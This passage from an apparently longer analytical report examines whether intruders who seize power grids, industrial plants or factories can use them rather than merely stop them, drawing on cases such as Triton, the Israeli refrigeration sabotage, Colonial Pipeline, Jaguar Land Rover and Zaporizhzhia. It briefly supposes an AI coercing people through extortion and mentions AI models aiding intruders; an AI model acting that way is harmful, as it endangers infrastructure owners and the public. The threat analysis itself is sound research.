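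Poland fits the pattern fairly well. The intruder spent eleven days on the smaller plant and caused an outage that its customers never noticed. At the large plant, the intruder had access for months, but the attack was blocked.

Almost any result fits the argument, because one can nearly always find afterwards that an operation lacked speed, intensity or control. The argument also tends to attribute the defenders' successes to the attackers' difficulties. Ukraine's blackouts were short largely because its companies still had staff who could run a substation by hand, and a more automated grid with fewer crews might have stayed dark for longer after the same attack. The October 2022 attack would be a better test, because it was apparently prepared quickly and did open the breakers, but nobody outside the utility knows how large its effect was.

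Still, the trade-off should constrain production more than sabotage. A saboteur can give up control once the breakers are open, but someone who wants the output has to keep control for as long as they need the output, and take enough of it to be worthwhile without the owner noticing.

### Diverting electricity

None of these attackers tried to use the power, so the cases can't show that using it is hard. That has to be argued from how grids work. If any product is as easy to use as to sabotage, electricity is a likely one. Every kilowatt-hour is the same, so an attacker would have no recipe to learn and no quality to check beyond voltage and frequency. The switches that cut off one district can also connect another, and the power arrives at once.

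But a switch can only join wires that already exist. To use the electricity, an intruder needs equipment that consumes it, connected by a line and a transformer of the right size. Otherwise the power goes to the grid's customers, and the plant's owner is paid for it. The Polish wind farms were close to ideal for an intruder who wanted power, because they had free fuel and no staff at their substations. Even with full control of one, the intruder could not have used its electricity without machines nearby and somebody to lay a cable to them.

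Most power stations need fuel, and an intruder at a gas or coal plant depends on deliveries that the owner orders and pays for. The intruder also relies on the owner's workers to repair leaks, clear faults and mend lines after storms. Even taking a plant by force may not be enough to keep it running. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and by that September all six of its reactors had stopped generating.

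Generation must also match consumption from one second to the next, because a grid stores very little energy of its own. What it does store is mostly in the spinning machines. When consumption exceeds generation, the machines slow down and the frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe, falls at a rate of roughly

50 × (shortfall in megawatts) ÷ (2 × stored energy in megajoules)

If an intruder connects a 20-megawatt load to a small isolated grid with 1,000 megajoules of energy in its rotors, without raising generation, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. Unless other generators make up the shortfall, it reaches 49 hertz after two seconds, which is about where European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. To keep the load running, the intruder would have to keep controlling the generators and the load together.

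Stealing 20 megawatts is easier on a large grid. Western and central Europe share one synchronised network, where the theft would change the frequency by about a thousandth of a hertz, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Other power stations would automatically make up the difference. Meters could still reveal the theft, because the company that runs the local lines can compare the electricity entering them with the amount its customers pay for.

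Being noticed doesn't always stop someone from taking power from a grid, either. In early 2018 Kosovo used more electricity than it generated, and Serbia, which was responsible for balancing the area, didn't make up the difference because of a political dispute between them. The association of European grid operators put the missing energy at 113 gigawatt-hours. From mid-January to early March the grid's frequency averaged 49.996 hertz, 0.008 per cent below the standard 50. Over those 50 days, ovens and alarm clocks that keep time by counting the grid's cycles fell almost six minutes behind from Portugal to Poland. The problem lasted for weeks even though engineers knew which area it came from. But Kosovo already had lines, crews and customers, and no neighbour was willing to cut it off, whereas an intruder on a network has none of these advantages.

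An intruder does seem able to divert some power through software. During a shortage, they could keep one favoured customer supplied by disconnecting others, since that customer's lines and machines are already in place. Those who lost their supply would complain, and the operators could reverse the switching, but the favoured customer would have had useful power in the meantime.

The other kind changes the record of who used what, without disrupting the grid. A 2010 FBI bulletin, which the journalist Brian Krebs published in 2012, describes a fraud in Puerto Rico in which people with inside knowledge charged a fee to alter customers' electronic meters so that they recorded less electricity than the customers used. The FBI thought the utility might be losing as much as $400 million a year. The customers were already connected, and the utility kept buying fuel, balancing the grid and sending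 out crews, but the fraudsters had to visit the meters in person.

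## Intruders who reached the controls: which did damage and which did not

An intruder who reaches a plant's controls can open a breaker or stop a controller with a command meant for that purpose. No plant has a command for wrecking a compressor, so an intruder who wants to do that has to work out which ordinary commands will wreck it in that particular plant. The cases below are ordered roughly by how much understanding of the equipment the intruders showed, from least to most.

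### Water utilities in the United States, 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a cyberattack hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). In Braham, workers noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, as the mayor confirmed in CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower typically holds about two days' supply, so nobody lost water. Crews in South St. Paul switched to manual operation and kept the service going.

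Accounts differ on how much residents noticed. On 30 July Help Net Security reported that no Minnesota city had asked people to change how they used their drinking water. On the same day National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reported that some communities had asked residents to use less water because stored water was limited. A day later Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) cited US officials as saying that some utilities had issued boil-water notices. Utilities issue these notices as a precaution, so they are not evidence that anyone's water was contaminated.

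It is also unclear who carried out the Minnesota attacks. CBS News reported that investigators were considering Iran, but also the possibility that someone had posed as Iranian. A memo sent to the water industry mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence tying it to the attacks, according to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

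A related campaign is better documented. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other US agencies, describes a group that since at least March had been reaching controllers connected directly to the internet, in water, energy and local government. The group copied the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. "In a few cases" this caused disruption and financial loss. At one site the intruders loaded a program that left the normal process running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

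Removing a plant's alarms and shutdown rules is more worrying than stopping a pump, but it only takes away the plant's protection. To break something, an intruder must also push the process into a dangerous state or wait for it to go wrong on its own. The agencies report disruption and lost money, but no wrecked equipment.

### ZionSiphon and Triton

The ZionSiphon malware was designed to sabotage water plants in Israel. It was supposed to check that it was running on an Israeli computer with water-treatment software, then raise chlorine levels and pressure. Because of an error, the country check would always fail and the malware would delete itself. The British security company Darktrace analysed the malware in 2026, and Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarises the findings.

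Most of the rest of the malware was unfinished. The function for raising chlorine only added a block of text to a settings file. The code for communicating with controllers partly worked for one industrial protocol and was incomplete for two others. The part that copied the malware to USB sticks did work. Nobody has reported a victim. The malware probably wouldn't have harmed one even without the error, though Darktrace thought it could have caused significant damage if activated.

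The makers of the Triton malware got much further, reaching the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017 after gaining access to its ordinary controls. Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, investigated and published an account that December. The intruders could already have stopped the plant, but instead they tried several times to load their own program into the safety controllers, which would have let them disable the protection while the plant kept running.

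The manufacturer had never published the protocol that engineers use to program these controllers, so the intruders must have worked it out themselves, perhaps with equipment they had obtained. The controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the copies. The intruders made a mistake that caused the copies to fail a check, so the controllers went into their safe state and the plant shut down. This happened twice in the summer of 2017. People at the plant blamed the first shutdown on faulty equipment, but US prosecutors, who later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute, attributed both to the malware.

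Neither trip damaged the plant, and the owner has not published how long either one lasted. There is strong evidence of what happened, but the intruders' aim has to be inferred. Mandiant had moderate confidence that they shut the plant down by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. To cause that damage, they would still have needed to push the process outside its operating limits, like the intruders in the American case, and the published analyses describe no tool for doing so.

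A mistake in a safety system usually stops the plant, because engineers design the system to fail that way. Triton's makers knew the controller well enough to reprogram it, but they ended up shutting the plant down, which they could have done at the start.

### A steel mill and a food factory

Some plants cannot stop safely. In its annual report for 2014, the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, described an attack on an unnamed German steel mill. The intruders entered the office network through targeted emails and then moved to the production network. Control components began to fail, the staff could not shut down a blast furnace in an orderly way, and the plant suffered massive damage.

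According to the BSI, the intruders knew the controls and the production process in detail. It did not say they meant to damage the furnace, and analysts at SANS soon pointed out that the damage might have been unintended. A blast furnace runs for years without a break, and if it is stopped in the wrong way, the iron can solidify inside. An aluminium smelter has a similar problem if it loses power for several hours. An intruder who knows only how to stop such a plant may therefore destroy it.

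The only evidence is a short passage in one official report, which gives no date, company or length of outage, and no owner has come forward.

In May 2026 refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food producer's plant because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. They expected a mechanical failure but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and locked them out by changing the login details.

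The plant had two refrigeration systems, both using carbon dioxide. On the older one, the intruder changed only setpoints, safety limits and alarms, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder erased the controller's configuration and forced open the valves that hold the gas pressure. Relief valves vented carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, as they should, but liquid carbon dioxide reached the compressors and destroyed three of them, because compressors are built to squeeze gas and liquid hardly compresses.

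According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, it took most of a week to replace the compressors with models that did not match, rework the system and refill it. The Kaspersky researchers thought the attackers understood industrial refrigeration and the weak points in its protection well. Cooling Post places both systems in one plant, while Kaspersky ICS CERT describes separate cases. Both accounts trace back to Profero, the security company that handled the response. Profero blames a group directed by the Iranian state, and the victim has not been named.

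It is hard to judge from the result how much the intruder knew about refrigeration. Forcing valves open is crude, and someone who opened everything might break a compressor by luck. But the intruder also altered the protection limits and alarms that might have saved the machines, and shut out the people who could have intervened, which suggests planning.

A researcher at the security company Claroty told CTech about another attack, in which somebody compromised a supermarket's refrigeration and its whole stock of produce defrosted. He gave it as an example of attackers choosing easy targets. An attacker can spoil food just by stopping the cooling.

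### Malware that spoiled calculations

The most expert sabotage in the group was done with fast16, malware that altered the results of engineering software without touching any machinery. It spread through Windows networks, and the software it affected simulates explosions and the compression of materials. The research group SentinelLabs described fast16 in 2026, but its core components date from 2005, two years before the earliest known sample of Stuxnet.

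Researchers at Symantec found that one part of the software intervened only when the density of the simulated material exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium has a density of about 19 at normal pressure and reaches 30 only when compressed in an imploding warhead. Above that threshold, the software reported pressures that were too low. Engineers who trusted those figures would have drawn the wrong conclusions about a nuclear weapon and seen no sign of tampering.

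Kaspersky ICS CERT infers that somebody used fast16 in practice, because its developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software. The evidence of their expertise is excellent, but nobody has identified a victim or a failed design.

| Case | Understanding of the equipment | Consequence | Downtime | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water utilities, 2026 | Little shown, mostly | Lost controls, some precautionary notices | 90 minutes at Braham; others ran by hand | Official for the intrusions, patchy for the effects |
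| ZionSiphon | Little | None known | None known | Good for the code; no known victim |
| Triton | High for the safety controllers, unclear for the process | Two trips | Unpublished | Strong for the trips, inferred for the aim |
| German steel mill | High, according to the BSI | Massive damage | Unpublished | One short official account |
| Israeli food producer | Apparently high | Three compressors destroyed | One night for the old system, most of a week for the new | One response company; victim unnamed |
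| fast16 | Exceptional, about weapons physics | Unknown | None known | Good for the code, none for the effect |

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that attacks which reach machinery can be sorted by a single factor, whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. The table mostly fits this claim but supports it less strongly than it appears to. ZionSiphon failed because of an ordinary programming error that had nothing to do with water, and Triton failed on a detail of the controller. People who understand a process well also tend to have time, money and good programmers, so a handful of cases can't show whether process knowledge or general competence made the difference.

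### What full access leaves to learn

Experiments can separate gaining access to a plant's controls from using them, because the researcher can simply grant the access. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2015, Marina Krotofil and Jason Larsen presented *Rocking the Pocket Book*, an attack on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, which is used in wood glue. Their hypothetical attacker wanted the plant to lose money for a long time while its owner blamed something else.

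"Rocking the Pocket Book", a 2015 paper on hacking chemical plants, divides an attack into five stages, of which getting access is only the first. In the discovery stage, the attacker finds out what the equipment is and how it fits together. In the control stage, the attacker learns how the process responds to changes. This is difficult because when one valve moves, other control loops compensate, and the disturbance may travel through several vessels before it sets off an alarm far from where it began. Only then can the attacker choose a way of doing damage, and the last stage is misleading whoever investigates.

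The attacker also had trouble measuring how much product was leaving the reactor. The plant had no instrument there to measure this, because its operators could do their jobs without one. The attacker had to estimate the figure from other readings.

The simulation was easier to attack than a real plant in one respect, because Krotofil and Larsen could restart it from the same point after every failure. But their goal was harder than wrecking the plant, since a vandal needn't keep it running or hide the cause. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi also set a harder goal than wreckage in their later laboratory work, where they considered an attacker who wanted a particular effect.

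Taken together, the experiments and the real cases leave someone who controls every output of a plant with several things to find out:

- Which physical device each signal moves. At the food plant even the owner's engineers had to trace every wire against the electrical drawings after the intruder erased that information.
- How the process will respond, how fast, and what the other controllers will do about it.
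- Which part will break, and under what conditions.
- What protection lies outside the software, such as a relief valve or a worker who hears something odd.
- Whether the attack is working, given that the plant's instruments were installed for somebody else's purposes.

Someone who wants to stop the plant can skip nearly all of this. Someone who wants to break a machine needs an answer to the third item and enough of the others to get there. Someone who wants to produce something needs all the answers for every part of the process, every day. The food plant shows the difference at a single site. The engineers had the drawings, the tools and full access to the building, and still took most of a week to get the newer system cold again.

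### How the vendors count

Two security companies, Kaspersky and Waterfall, publish figures on how often attacks have physical effects, and both sell protection against such attacks. Kaspersky is a Russian company known for antivirus software, and Waterfall is an Israeli company that sells hardware for isolating control networks.

Kaspersky's review of research published in the second quarter of 2026 covers about forty cases, by Help Net Security's count. The attacks could have happened at any time, so the review includes malware from 2005. Most cases involve phishing, spying or theft from office computers. Few of the attacks reached machinery, and Kaspersky's researchers called many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

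Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks watched strangers probe industrial controllers at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. It recorded more than 235,000 requests to read data and a little over 3,000 attempts to change it. All the attempts to change data came from a single address, and Cato did not assess whether those attempts had any effect.

Another Kaspersky publication, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), includes only incidents that victims confirmed in public. It lists 163 and describes five under attacks on control systems, some of which had happened in 2025. Staff ran a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, by hand for about 16 hours. A student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes with a false radio alarm. Intruders falsified fuel readings at American petrol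 stations, altered equipment settings at waterworks in five Polish towns, and failed to disrupt a Swedish power plant. None of the five accounts includes a wrecked machine.

Waterfall counted 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 the year before. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, include only deliberate, publicly disclosed attacks that they are confident about, in manufacturing, transport, building automation and critical infrastructure. They count attacks that only delayed production, and attacks that reached only office computers if production was disrupted as a result. According to Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, 23 of the 57 were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, 11 were by hacktivists and three were by states. Nobody has identified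 the attackers in the other 20, though Ginter and colleagues think that most were ransomware too.

So the figure of 57 mainly counts stoppages, and many of the attackers may never have reached a controller. In about 65 per cent of cases, the public reports don't explain how the attack affected operations. Waterfall roughly estimates that direct compromise of control equipment accounted for about 30 per cent in earlier years.

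The criteria also exclude some destructive attacks. Waterfall treated the Polish attack of December 2025 as a near miss and did not count it because power and heat kept flowing, even though the intruder had ruined control devices at wind and solar farms. That is reasonable for a count of lost production, but the figure can't be used as a count of broken equipment.

### Does access readily yield destruction?

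The record supports the claim that intruders who reach a plant's controls can readily stop it. People with modest skills have stopped pumps and turbines, usually through equipment left exposed. Hacktivists halted a small Polish hydroelectric plant this way in 2025, and opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam. Some stoppages, as in Braham, were brief or went unnoticed by the public, but that was because staff and stored water made up for them.

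Known cases of wrecked machinery are few, and in the best documented ones, Stuxnet and the food plant, the attackers apparently understood how the equipment would fail. Some equipment can be damaged without that knowledge. Control electronics are easy to ruin, because an intruder can erase the software they need to start, and Ginter and colleagues warn that a site with many obsolete controllers and no spares could be down for weeks or months. Plants like the steel mill have no quick and safe way to stop, so interrupting them can damage them. Other machinery breaks for reasons anyone can guess. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions an incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a water main, and most people know that too much pressure can burst a pipe.

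A defender of the stronger claim can reply that destruction is rare because few intruders have tried it. Most want money, and Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals have little interest in physical harm because it is bad for business. States may also hold back for fear of retaliation, as Kello argued.

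This is a good reply, and it rules out any argument from frequency alone. A better comparison includes only intruders who reached the controls and seem to have wanted to break machinery. Counting generously, there are four such cases. Stuxnet and the food plant attack succeeded, while Kyiv in 2016 and Triton in Saudi Arabia didn't. Two successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 93 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The two failures count against "readily" because both groups belonged to well-resourced organisations, had spent months or years on the work, and failed on a technical detail after they had got in. Both did manage to stop something, though.

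The public record is also incomplete. Companies that foil an attack have little reason to announce it, so there are probably more failed attacks than anyone knows of, which would make destruction look easier than it is. Some owners must also have mistaken sabotage for ordinary breakdown, as people at the Saudi plant did after the first trip, which would make destruction look harder. Ginter and colleagues say their figures are certain to be too low. A machine that needs replacing is harder to hide than a lost shift, so under-reporting probably leaves out more stoppages than wreckage, but nobody has measured this.

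The barrier between access and physical effects may also be getting lower. Dragos, which also sells industrial security, says that several groups that used to look around a plant's systems and leave have begun to map control loops and copy alarm data. TechTarget reports that Dragos sees this as removing the last practical barrier. That seems too strong, since Krotofil and Larsen's attacker had a complete map and still had most of the work to do. But the groups would have little reason to collect this information if they thought access was enough.

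Software can also supply some of the missing knowledge. An AI model identified the industrial gateway of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, for an intruder, but the attempt to get through it failed. American agencies have warned that AI-generated scripts sharply reduce the expertise needed to attack Siemens controllers, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*. That warning is about the expertise needed to break into a controller. Knowing what would destroy the pump it controls is a separate skill, which a refrigeration engineer may have without being able to program.

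## Ransomware: turning the power to stop production into money

Ransomware gangs can stop a plant without knowing how to break a pump, and often without reaching a controller. They encrypt a company's files and charge for the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Most of this happens on the office network, which is much the same in a car factory as in an insurance company.

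### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. The control-room supervisor ordered a halt, staff began closing the pipeline at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles had stopped. These timings come from the chief executive's written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021).

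A criminal group called DarkSide had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and had encrypted the company's office systems. The supervisor stopped the pipeline to keep the malware away from the network that controls it. Blount said that even a one per cent chance that criminals were in that network was reason enough to stop (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A month later, investigators had confirmed no evidence that DarkSide had reached the control network, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing.

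Blount told the senators in June that seven finance systems were only then coming back. The pipeline had already been running without them for almost four weeks, which is evidence against the suggestion in some news reports at the time that Colonial had stopped mainly because it couldn't bill its customers.

Shutting down a pipeline of that length safely takes process knowledge, which Colonial's own staff supplied. They kept the line under pressure so that it would restart faster, and sent people out to read the gauges. DarkSide didn't need to know anything about pipelines, because it only had to leave Colonial unsure how far the intrusion had spread. Intruders often fail to wreck machinery even after reaching the controls, but Colonial could not count on that.

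Colonial ran some local lines by hand within hours. Within days it had moved nearly a million barrels this way, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, less than half of what the pipeline normally carries in one day. Many of the older workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had been retiring, Blount said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Executives judged that paying the ransom and restarting with the computers would be faster. Service resumed on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the halt. By then drivers had fought in queues and filled bin bags with petrol.

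Colonial decided to negotiate on the day of the attack and paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, the next day. The decryption key worked, though Blount called it imperfect. Colonial didn't need it, because it could restore its systems from backups, an investigator explained in Government Technology. In June the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins. That was 85 per cent of the ransom, but bitcoin's price had fallen, so it was worth only about half of what Colonial had paid in dollars. The criminals kept about 11 bitcoins, worth roughly $400,000.

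### Norsk Hydro, 2019

In the early hours of 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with plants in many countries. The company announced that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible (Hydro, 2019).

The attack affected some of Hydro's businesses much more than others. The smelters kept running almost normally with more manual work, which was fortunate because a smelter, like a blast furnace, is hard to stop safely. But several plants in Extruded Solutions, the division that presses hot aluminium into shapes such as window frames, stopped for a time because they couldn't connect to their production systems. A week after the attack, the division was producing at 70 to 80 per cent, according to Hydro's update of 26 March 2019.

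The difference is probably because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes whatever customers have ordered. Staff who can't see the orders don't know what to make, even if every machine works.

Hydro refused to pay and restored its systems from backups. It estimated the loss for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 to 75 million), roughly half of it in the first week. By its third-quarter report, Hydro (2019) had recognised only 33 million kroner of insurance compensation and expected more.

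### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Attackers struck the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) on 31 August 2025. Within hours the company shut down its own systems, which halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, India and China. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware was designed to encrypt the backup servers as well as the main ones, and that the shutdown kept the attackers from taking over the whole network.

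JLR (2025) began a phased restart on 8 October, after a shutdown of about five weeks, and reached normal output by mid-November. Nobody has shown that the intruders touched the machines that build the cars. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their economic harm, thought the decision to shut down suggested a risk that they had, but took the October restart as a sign that any damage to those machines was probably small. The encryption impressed specialists who worked on the case, but it required no knowledge of how to weld a car body.

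JLR reported £196 million of costs from the incident in one quarter and another £64 million in the next (JLR, 2026). These figures leave out the profit on cars it didn't build. Its annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, according to JLR's full-year results (2026), but US tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the retirement of old Jaguar models caused part of the fall.

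Some of JLR's suppliers cut pay or laid off staff. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. That estimate, made in October, is probably too high, because it assumed that full production would not return until early January. Production was back to normal in mid-November. The Centre modelled JLR's loss at £108 million for each week without production and assumed a steady recovery. On those assumptions, the earlier return would take roughly £400 million off JLR's share alone.

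JLR never received a ransom demand. The attackers warned the company not to go to the British authorities and promised to make contact within 72 hours. JLR called in investigators anyway. Five people familiar with the investigation told Goldman and colleagues that a Russian group was responsible, but whether the Russian state directed it is unresolved. A former British defence minister has called the attack state-sponsored, though he said he was not relying on an official assessment by his old ministry, according to UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover*. If he is right, stopping production may have been the attackers' only aim. Alternatively, ordinary criminals may have lost access to the network before they could demand a ransom.

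### Getting paid without running the plant

Extortion lets a blackmailer profit from a plant that is hard to commandeer. They don't have to supply materials, repairs or process knowledge, because the owner's staff go on running the plant. The blackmailer takes some of the proceeds as money and can use it to buy fuel, aluminium or a car from somebody else. An AI that could coerce people would have the same option.

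An intruder who can stop production can therefore gain some of its benefits. Sabotaging a plant is still easier than using it for an intruder who tries to run it, but the asymmetry doesn't apply in the same way to one who can frighten the people already running it.

It is less clear how much a gang could obtain by threats besides money, and these cases suggest it would have difficulty. JLR was ordered to stay away from the authorities and ignored the order. Colonial paid, but it had also called the FBI within hours. Goods would be harder to extort than money or silence. Bitcoin can be transferred in minutes, but a gang that demanded petrol would have to name a delivery place, where the police could wait. A gang that demanded a new product would have to keep up its threat for months while the owner bought tools and retrained staff.

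To draw a regular income from one plant, an attacker would also need a lasting hold on it. A protection racket can collect from a shop every week because the shopkeeper can't get rid of the gang. Colonial, Hydro and JLR all restored their systems, and JLR had specialists remove the intruders from its network. When the victim can recover like this, a ransom is closer to a single theft than to a share of the business.

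### What makes a victim pay

Ransomware does its damage before the bargaining starts, so the victim already knows the attacker can cause harm and is unsure only whether it can recover without help. Colonial had good backups but needed days to check them. It decided to negotiate on the first day, in effect buying insurance in case the backups turned out to be useless.

The victim must also believe that paying will end the trouble. A gang may supply a decryption key that doesn't work, publish the stolen files anyway or come back later, and US agencies advise against paying partly for these reasons. A gang that wants future victims to pay has some reason to keep its word, but a one-time attacker has much less.

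Both beliefs can go into a rough rule. If the victim looks only at the stoppage, paying makes sense when

chance that the backups fail × chance that the key works × days saved × loss per day > ransom

Suppose Colonial saw a 30 per cent chance that its backups would fail and an 80 per cent chance that the key would work, and expected a working key to save four days. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × 4, or about one day. Paying $4.4 million would be worthwhile if a day's stoppage cost more than about $4.6 million, which is under five cents for each gallon the pipeline normally carries in a day. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why Blount could reasonably pay for a key he turned out not to need, especially as he says he was weighing the country's interests as well as the company's. By the same calculation, Hydro had little reason to pay, because a key is worth almost nothing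 when the backups are almost certain to work.

Finally, the attacker needs a way to collect the ransom. DarkSide had one, but the US government still recovered most of the bitcoins. Sanctions can also be an obstacle. Paying a group on the US sanctions list may be illegal, so Colonial's advisers checked repeatedly that DarkSide wasn't on it. An attacker whom the victim is forbidden to pay can still stop the plant, but is in a much weaker position to demand a ransom.

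### How little of the loss the attackers captured

| Case | Who stopped production | How long | Loss | Ransom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | The control-room supervisor, as a precaution | About five and a half days | Fuel shortages on the East Coast | $4.4 million paid, 85 per cent of the bitcoins recovered |
| Norsk Hydro | The company isolated its plants; some could not run without their production systems | Partial; worst-hit division at 70–80 per cent after a week | 550–650 million kroner in half a year | None paid |
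| Jaguar Land Rover | The company, by shutting down its systems | About five weeks, then a gradual return until mid-November | £260 million in direct costs; perhaps £1.9 billion across the UK | No demand made |

Two of the three attacks earned the attackers nothing. The third, on the pipeline, brought in a ransom of less than one cent for each gallon the pipeline would normally have carried while it was down. The same sum is about 6 per cent of Hydro's loss and less than 0.2 per cent of the estimated loss to Britain from the attack on JLR.

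The attacker's share is small partly because a decryption key can only shorten the rest of the outage, not undo the losses so far. Much of the harm also falls on people the attacker can't charge. Colonial doesn't own the fuel in its pipeline, and the drivers who couldn't fill their tanks took no part in the negotiation. Neither did the thousands of firms that lost business when JLR stopped building cars. The victim will consider some of these losses, as Blount says he did, but it has no reason to pay their full value.

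Three famous cases can't establish what share of their potential losses victims typically pay. These cases are famous because the losses were so large, and a small company with no backups might well pay a larger share. A low share need not deter criminals. DarkSide got into Colonial with one password, so even a ransom far smaller than the damage could be worth many times the effort, and a gang that fails with one company can try the next.

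## Seized plants that need their staff and suppliers: Zaporizhzhia and Taiwan's chip factories

A ransomware gang never has to run the plant it stops, but an army that captures a plant can at least try to run it. The army holds the buildings and machines, and nobody can end its access by unplugging a network cable. Russia has held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine since 2022. China has never seized Taiwan's chip factories, which make most of the advanced processors that AI systems run on, but companies and governments have considered what would happen if it did.

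### Zaporizhzhia since March 2022

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors and a capacity of 5.7 gigawatts. Russian troops captured it on 3 and 4 March 2022. It has generated no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026).

Nuclear fuel gives off heat long after a reactor stops, so electric pumps have to keep cooling water moving past it. Since its reactors stopped generating electricity in September 2022, the plant has been using power instead of supplying it.

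In October 2022 Russian specialists took over management of the Zaporizhzhia plant, under a company set up by part of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The reactors have been in cold shutdown, with their cooling water below boiling point, since April 2024. Both dates come from *ЗАЭС получила лицензию на эксплуатацию энергоблока №2* (2026), by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

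The Zaporizhzhia plant lost much of its water when the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in mid-2023. It no longer had enough to cool six working reactors, according to the IAEA's *Update 297* (2025). Eleven new wells supply enough for reactors that are shut down.

The plant also had ten power lines connecting it to the grid before the war, but only one was working by June 2025. The main line went down on 24 March 2026 (Space War, *Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant reconnected to grid*). Crews repaired it that June after months of ceasefire negotiations, but damage to a substation 100 kilometres away kept it out of use (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026).

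The back-up line failed in August. The plant went without outside power for 18 days, until the IAEA brokered a local ceasefire that allowed repairs (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Crews repaired a back-up transformer during a later ceasefire, but shelling destroyed it again in November, according to UA.News' *A transformer was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*.

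On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its last working power line, and its emergency diesel generators took over for the 28th time in the war. The operators cut the number of running generators from four to two and turned off the heating, although it was freezing outside. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days with two generators running, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). The plant was still on diesel on 1 December, its spokeswoman told the Russian state agency TASS (*Zaporozhye NPP remains without external power for six days*). Russia proposed a ceasefire from 5 December to repair the line and said that Ukraine had not replied, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*.

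Meanwhile Russia has been preparing to restart the reactors. Its nuclear regulator licensed unit 1 in December 2025 and unit 2 in February 2026. By November it had also licensed unit 6, and the operators expected a licence for unit 3 in March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). The operators say a licence does not guarantee a restart. In September 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, announced that he had approved a restart plan, to begin once the "military risks" were gone. Rosatom had spoken of restarting before but had never mentioned a specific plan, according to *Лихачëв* in The Insider, a Russian news site.

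### Which obstacles would outlast the war

The fighting is enough to explain why the Zaporizhzhia plant is shut. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that all parties generally agreed it could not operate while the war endangered it. Russia has never tried to run the plant in peacetime, so nobody knows how successful it would be.

Law has been a much smaller obstacle. Russia temporarily recognised the licences that Ukraine's regulator had issued, extended some of them, and then began issuing its own. At the IAEA's General Conference, 63 countries supported a resolution calling for the plant's return to Ukrainian control, but Russia can ignore it because it issues the licences itself.

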